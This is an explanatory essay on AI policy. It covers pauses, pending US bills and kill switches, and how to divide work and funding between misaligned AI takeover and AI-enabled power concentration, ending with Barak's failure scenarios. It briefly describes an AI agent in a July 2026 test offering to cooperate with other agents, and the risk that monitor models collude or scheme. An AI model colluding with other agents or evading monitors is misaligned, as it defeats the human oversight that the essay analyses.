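Pausing development of more capable AI would reduce the risk of misaligned takeover during the pause and give alignment researchers more time. But if only the most careful companies or countries took part, less careful ones could overtake them. Progress might also be unusually fast after the pause, because companies would have accumulated more chips.

A pause would have a mixed effect on power concentration. It would delay the point at which a few people had exclusive access to superintelligence, but police and armies could keep using the AI they already had. In the earlier example, the tools for repression arrived a year before superintelligence, and a regime had a 5 percent chance each year of entrenching itself for good. A five-year pause would extend that gap to six years and raise the chance of entrenchment before superintelligence from 5 percent to about 26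 percent. If legislators used the pause to pass laws that cut the yearly chance to 1 percent, the total would be about 6 percent.

These numbers are only illustrative, and they depend on the assumption that a regime could make itself permanent with the AI available during the pause. If the regime needed robot soldiers and AI officials that did not exist yet, a pause would delay both dangers. A pause would help less against gradual disempowerment, since companies could keep replacing workers with existing models, though people would have longer to adapt.

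A pause could make power concentration worse if it applied only to releases. Companies would keep improving their internal models, which would give a potential plotter the exclusive access he wanted.

A lasting ban also needs somebody to enforce it. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would stop advanced AI development until new federal safety rules were in place. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). This would give a lot of authority to a department whose head the president could dismiss. The risk of concentrated power would be smaller if the department could not build advanced AI itself and companies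 could challenge its orders in court.

### Who could block a model in the United States

The US government has already restricted models without a law written for that purpose. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that the government had issued an export control directive suspending the use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, including those living in the United States. The order was so complex that Anthropic suspended access for all its customers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticises the government for using an untried power based on an "obscure, unclear, and debatable evaluation" of an alleged safety flaw.

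Under a separate voluntary arrangement, the government had up to 30 days to test new models before general release. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that developers could apparently release the models despite the government's concerns. By October, the administration had what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system. It had not published the rules, and it was unclear which models they covered. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, later gave developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

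The executive branch already has considerable power over AI companies, much of it informal. A law could increase that power, but it could also limit the power by setting public criteria that a court can enforce.

Hashim and colleagues compare the three main bills before Congress in December 2026, none of which has become law. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

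| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main government powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Approve or refuse each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases, and limit the pace of development |

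The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary the most power. He could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous and issue emergency orders to halt a model. Because the president can fire the secretary, a president could press him to block companies that had refused a demand and approve those that had complied. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this more than a theoretical concern. But the power to stop a model is much less useful for a coup than the power to command the model, unless a president uses the power to stop models to give a friendly company a monopoly.

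Choosing who tests the models also involves a trade-off. Government evaluators inside a company could examine its models closely, and a plotting company executive would find it hard to keep them out, but they would answer to the executive branch. Independent organisations are harder for a president to control, but they may be lenient if the companies choose and pay them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act addressed this by having the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, check every year that the auditors were independent.

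The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company deployed a model internally, as well as before it released one. Testing before internal deployment helps against misaligned AI that could do damage inside the company, and against executives who keep the best models for themselves. MONITOR's licensing system, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, applies to releases, so it might miss both dangers.

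Limits on the pace of AI development could also help against both dangers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body in the Commerce Department, could restrict how fast a company's models improve and require people to stay meaningfully involved. Hashim and colleagues think it could effectively ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would make it harder for an intelligence explosion to escape human control or to put one company far ahead of the rest, and companies would still employ people who could report wrongdoing. However, a regulator that enforced the limits against only some companies would be deciding which company gets ahead.

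The courts would provide another check. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a victim could seek compensation even if the regulator did nothing. This liability would give companies a strong reason to prevent misalignment. It would be less relevant to a coup, because a plotter intends what his AI does and expects to control the courts if he succeeds.

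The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises due process and would limit the emergency power to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". How well this restrains a secretary will depend on who decides whether a danger meets that standard and how quickly a company can appeal.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which preserves an important check because governors and state regulators do not answer to the president. The earlier July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called FRONTIER's predecessor, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed,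 but considered it harmful overall because it would have displaced so many state laws.

Limits on the government can also leave the companies unchecked. In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and might have made stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today.

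The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if it judged a system capable of catastrophic harm. Such a switch could stop an AI that was attacking people or an executive who was using one to stage a coup. But a plotter who controlled the switch could also use it to disable systems that opponents relied on.

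Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If METR's recent trend continued, AI's time horizon would become 32 times as long in that period. Until then, the secretary would have broad discretion without most of the standards meant to guide it. Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by making each emergency order expire after a few weeks unless a judge renewed it. The judge would need access to the model and to experts independent of both the company and the government. Otherwise, a dangerous system could go back into use because the court did not understand the evidence.

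## How writers divide attention and money between the two

80,000 Hours ranks takeover by misaligned AI first on its list of the world's most pressing problems, with extreme power concentration close behind, but it advises most people not to work directly on power concentration yet. The charity ranks problems by how much good one more person could do rather than by how dangerous they are, so two people who agree about the size of both dangers can still disagree about where the next worker or dollar should go.

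### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the charity 80,000 Hours, considers a problem's scale, neglectedness and solvability, along with how well a particular person would fit the work. Scale is how much is at stake, neglectedness is how little work and money a problem receives relative to its size, and solvability is how much progress extra effort would bring. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines solvability as the percentage of a problem that doubling the resources spent on it would solve. Doubling might solve 10 to 100 percent of an easy problem but only 1 percent of a hard one.

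80,000 Hours multiplies these factors, so a smaller problem can rank above a larger one if hardly anyone is working on it. Suppose 100 firefighters are fighting a factory fire and one is fighting a house fire. The factory fire is larger, but the next firefighter may do more good at the house.

80,000 Hours also uses the idea of a "world portfolio", the ideal division of the world's effort among all social problems, and looks for the problems that fall furthest short of their ideal share. If everyone followed its advice, the charity would have to change its list of priority problems. Someone can therefore believe that takeover should have more workers in total than power concentration and still send the next worker to power concentration.

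### The 80,000 Hours ranking

The charity 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, and until recently it mainly meant misaligned AI. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), it added AI-enabled power grabs near the top. It wrote that work on power grabs "might be even more important" than work on takeover, because so few people do it. It also warned that power grabs might not be a big additional problem if people dealt with the other problems on its list. It put gradual disempowerment in a separate group of emerging problems.

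In 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, co-founder Benjamin Todd says loss of control of AI, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics are "nearly tied" at the top. He adds that the right person might do even more good by pioneering a newer area such as gradual disempowerment.

In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar gives the problem the charity's highest priority rating but tells most readers just to bear it in mind. There are few jobs in the field, and nobody knows what works because so few people have tried to reduce the risk. But she thinks working on it is probably the best option for people who are well placed to help.

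Hadshar also fears that badly done work could backfire. Publicity might alert people who stand to gain from concentrated power, leading them to oppose safeguards, or give people the idea of seizing power. It might also start a scramble for power, because anyone who thinks others are trying to seize control has a reason to try first. Soldiers face a similar problem in Singh's account of coups. Publicity about misaligned takeover carries less of this risk because hardly anyone wants such a takeover.

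She suggests that researchers can guard against these risks by using less provocative language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". They can also favour work that a plotter would find hard to use, such as audits, over detailed descriptions of how to seize power. She adds that people who doubt their judgement on such a sensitive subject, or have nobody to check it, should probably work on something else.

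These are good reasons to be careful about what to publish, but weaker reasons to keep the field small. Forethought published detailed coup scenarios in April 2025, so would-be plotters can already read them. To stop a plot, legislators and company employees also need to know what one might look like.

### How many people and how much money

80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, based on a 2025 analysis that counted roughly 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 non-technical ones. It thinks only tens of people focus directly on preventing AI-enabled power concentration. Hadshar knew of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations, and fewer who worked on this full time.

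Both counts depend on who is included. In 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Zershaaneh Qureshi notes that the 2025 analysis covered only organisations that call their work AI safety. She estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important risks from advanced AI, a broader group than alignment researchers. For comparison, the Nature Conservancy, an environmental organisation, alone employs 3,000 to 4,000 people.

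The funding gap also seems large, although the figures are rough. Todd's upper estimate of spending on alignment and control is around $1 billion. As of September 2025, Hadshar knew of only one public round of grants for AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million, though private funding was also available.

That programme was the Future of Life Institute's *Mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. One of its projects is an index of how AI enables power concentration under different types of government. Another pays for research on safeguards that users cannot easily remove from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These safeguards could also prevent terrorists from misusing AI, so a grant's label does not always show which danger the grant reduces.

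Funding has grown since then. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on July 2, 2026, offered grants of typically $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months. Two grants at the top of that range would cost as much in a year as the whole earlier programme. Longview also offered to support individuals, typically for about three months, while they moved into the field. It hoped to attract lawyers, economists, journalists and former military officers as well as AI researchers.

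Longview's call for proposals lists twelve priority areas, including secret loyalties, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and building data centres in democracies. Longview thinks AI could plausibly enable hard-to-reverse steps towards extreme power concentration within five years, so it prefers projects that produce useful results within months. It asks applicants how their work could backfire and whether it could worsen other extreme risks, such as those from power-seeking AI. In *New RFP on extreme power concentration*, the programme officer who launched the call describes the problem as possibly one of the most important and neglected in the world.

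### A worked example

To compare the next worker in a large field with the next worker in a small one, we need an assumption about how quickly extra effort loses its value. In a post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that the expected benefit of work on a problem of unknown difficulty often grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent:

benefit = k × log(resources) + constant

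Every doubling then brings the same benefit, whether a field grows from 50 people to 100 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The benefit of one more worker falls in proportion to the number already there, which gives this rule:

value of the next worker = (chance of the disaster × how bad it would be × how well it responds to work) ÷ existing workers

Suppose, for illustration, that misaligned takeover has a 10 percent chance of happening and 1,000 people working to prevent it, while power concentration has a 5 percent chance and 50 people. If the two outcomes are equally bad and respond equally well to work, the next worker does ten times as much good on power concentration (0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001) as on takeover (0.10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0001).

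Comparing the effects of doubling each field leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that doubling the number of people working on either danger would reduce its probability by a tenth. It would then take 1,000 more people to reduce the chance of takeover from 10 to 9 percent, but only 50 more to achieve half as large a reduction in the chance of power concentration, from 5 to 4.5 percent.

But the advantage disappears if power concentration would be half as bad as takeover and one-fifth as responsive to work, because 10 × ½ × ⅕ = 1. The table shows how these two changes affect the value of the next worker. It also gives the best division of all 1,050 workers, assuming anyone could do either job. In the best division, moving one person from either field to the other would gain nothing.

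| Power concentration compared with takeover | Value of its next worker, compared with takeover's | Best division of workers (takeover / concentration) |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad and equally responsive | 10 times | 700 / 350 |
| Half as bad | 5 times | 840 / 210 |
| One-fifth as responsive | 2 times | about 955 / 95 |
| Half as bad and one-fifth as responsive | Equal | 1,000 / 50 |

In every row, most of the workers are assigned to takeover, even where the next worker would do ten times as much good on power concentration as on takeover. In the last row, the division that first looked lopsided is already the best one.

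The forum post's examples of solvability range from 1 to 100 percent, so a fivefold difference in responsiveness is quite possible. Todd observes that the biggest and most neglected problems tend to be somewhat harder to solve, so a problem may have few people working on it partly because there are few good projects.

The number of existing workers is just as open to dispute. Many judges, journalists and civil liberties lawyers try to stop people from abusing power, though few of them focus on AI. If their efforts equaled those of another 950 specialists, power concentration would have 1,000 workers, and the next worker would do twice as much good on takeover as on power concentration. Someone who trusts existing institutions could reach this conclusion without disagreeing about either danger.

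The logarithmic assumption is also least reliable for very small fields. It implies that the second person to join a field does far more good than the fiftieth, but the earliest researchers may spend years working out which projects are worth doing, and later ones could then achieve more.

### Three rules for choosing

People who think alignment should come first argue that everything else depends on it. Rogero, for instance, expects that anyone who builds a superintelligence without solving alignment will lose control of it, so preventing that person from becoming a dictator would achieve little. 80,000 Hours partly concedes this, saying that power grabs might add little danger if people solved the other problems. But Todd argues that solving alignment would not put humanity "out of the woods", because people could use an aligned AI to concentrate power.

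Some people need to start working on power concentration before anyone has solved alignment, because laws and independent oversight usually take years to establish and a fast takeoff might leave only months. Which problem someone should work on also depends on their skills. 80,000 Hours thinks someone might have 100 times as much impact in a job that suits them better. A constitutional lawyer could do more good by drafting limits on emergency powers than by retraining as an alignment researcher, even if takeover were the greater danger.

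Another approach is to fund whatever is most neglected. Davidson used this reasoning when he ranked extra work on preventing coups above extra work on preventing AI takeover. *Against neglectedness* objects that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight with little justification. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that neglect is a weak guide to the impact of extra work when other funders are well informed, are fairly rational and have similar values. If such funders have examined a problem and declined to support it, the opportunities may be poor.

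Whether more funding would help depends on why a problem is neglected. The detailed case that AI could enable coups appeared only in 2025, so many funders may not have had time to respond, which would be a good reason to give more. But some people may have stayed away because they feared a backlash or could not think of a useful project, and more money would not remove those obstacles. If the applications Longview received included few good proposals, that would suggest money is not the main constraint.

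The advantage of working in a neglected field also shrinks as people join it. In the worked example, if 500 people worked on power concentration instead of 50, one more person would do the same amount of good on either danger.

A funder could instead support measures that help against both dangers, such as audits for hidden goals. These may suit a funder who cannot decide which danger deserves more, but specialised work may still be more valuable. Suppose an audit project is 60 percent as effective against each danger as a project devoted to that danger alone. If a specialised project on either danger is worth 1, the audit project is worth 1.2 and is the better choice. If the project on power concentration is worth 10 and the one on takeover is worth 1, the audit project is worth 6.6, so the project on power concentration is better. At 60 percent effectiveness, the audit project is the better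 choice only if neither specialised project is worth more than one and a half times the other.

Funding categories could also put projects that address both dangers at a disadvantage. Longview asked for proposals that focus tightly on extreme power concentration rather than on neighbouring issues such as AI safety. But one of its priority areas covers secure records of training data and controls on access to model weights, which would help against both.

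### Barak's list of ways things could go wrong

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, doubts that a bad outcome would have a single cause. In July 2026, he published an essay, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, in which he imagines that the arrival of advanced AI has gone very badly. The year is not a forecast. He describes five kinds of failure, which can overlap:

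- People use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
- Misaligned AI disempowers people or causes mass harm.
- A few people gain control of the United States or other democracies, through extreme wealth or authoritarian rule.
- Authoritarian countries gain power over democratic ones.
- Many smaller problems combine into what he calls a "hot mess".

Barak thinks the last of these is the most likely if things go badly. In one version, people blame AI for job losses, public opposition slows data centre construction, and companies reserve scarce computing power for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the US government panics and bars new models from general release, so only AI companies and national security agencies can use the best systems. China begins its own secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary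 lead and is tempted to strike first.

The ban on releases in this story is a response to one danger, but it makes another worse. Barak therefore carefully weighs controlling AI more tightly against distributing it more widely. He thinks neither extreme would turn out well, but he is especially worried about concentrated power. He wants restrictions to address specific, measurable risks, and he opposes handing more control to a supposedly good AI or reserving the best systems for a chosen few.

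Barak trusts oversight more than an AI's good character. He shares the aim of the rules in Claude's constitution against helping anyone seize power, but believes that relying on a model's character to prevent this is "doomed to fail". A model working in a classified setting may know too little about the outside world to recognise a plot. Armed forces will want systems that follow predictable rules, and will press companies for versions that refuse less often. He also does not want an AI to decide for itself when to leak state secrets.

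He would instead give strong AI to legislators, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens so they can watch the government. An AI monitor could read far more documents than any human inspector. People could also erase its memory afterwards, which might make it safer to show it classified material.

This plan depends on trustworthy monitors. Barak thinks current models show only "bounded misalignment", meaning they may pursue a task in the wrong way but do not secretly pursue an unrelated goal. If he is right, a model assigned to monitor another is unlikely to conspire with it. The July 2026 incident mostly fits this description. The agent that offered to cooperate with others in that test shared a task with them, so researchers would still need to test whether a monitor with a different task would refuse such an offer. Barak accepts that more capable models might start to scheme.

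He recommends technical safety research first because it would help in nearly every scenario, including by making AI reliable enough for oversight. He also wants better cybersecurity, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, laws against AI-enabled surveillance and power grabs, and a wide distribution of AI's economic benefits. A funder who supported only alignment research and coup prevention would miss much of this list. But the "hot mess" is so broad that almost any worthwhile project could count as preventing it, so it is a poor guide to what to fund first.

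Barak supports considering a verified pause in AI development, but he does not want fear to end the wide release of advanced models. He argues that if companies trust an AI enough to use it for national security or to train its successor, they should also be able to make it safe for the public. By the same reasoning, if the employees who spoke to Axios are right that the strongest internal models are too unsafe to release, companies may also need to stop using them to build the next ones.
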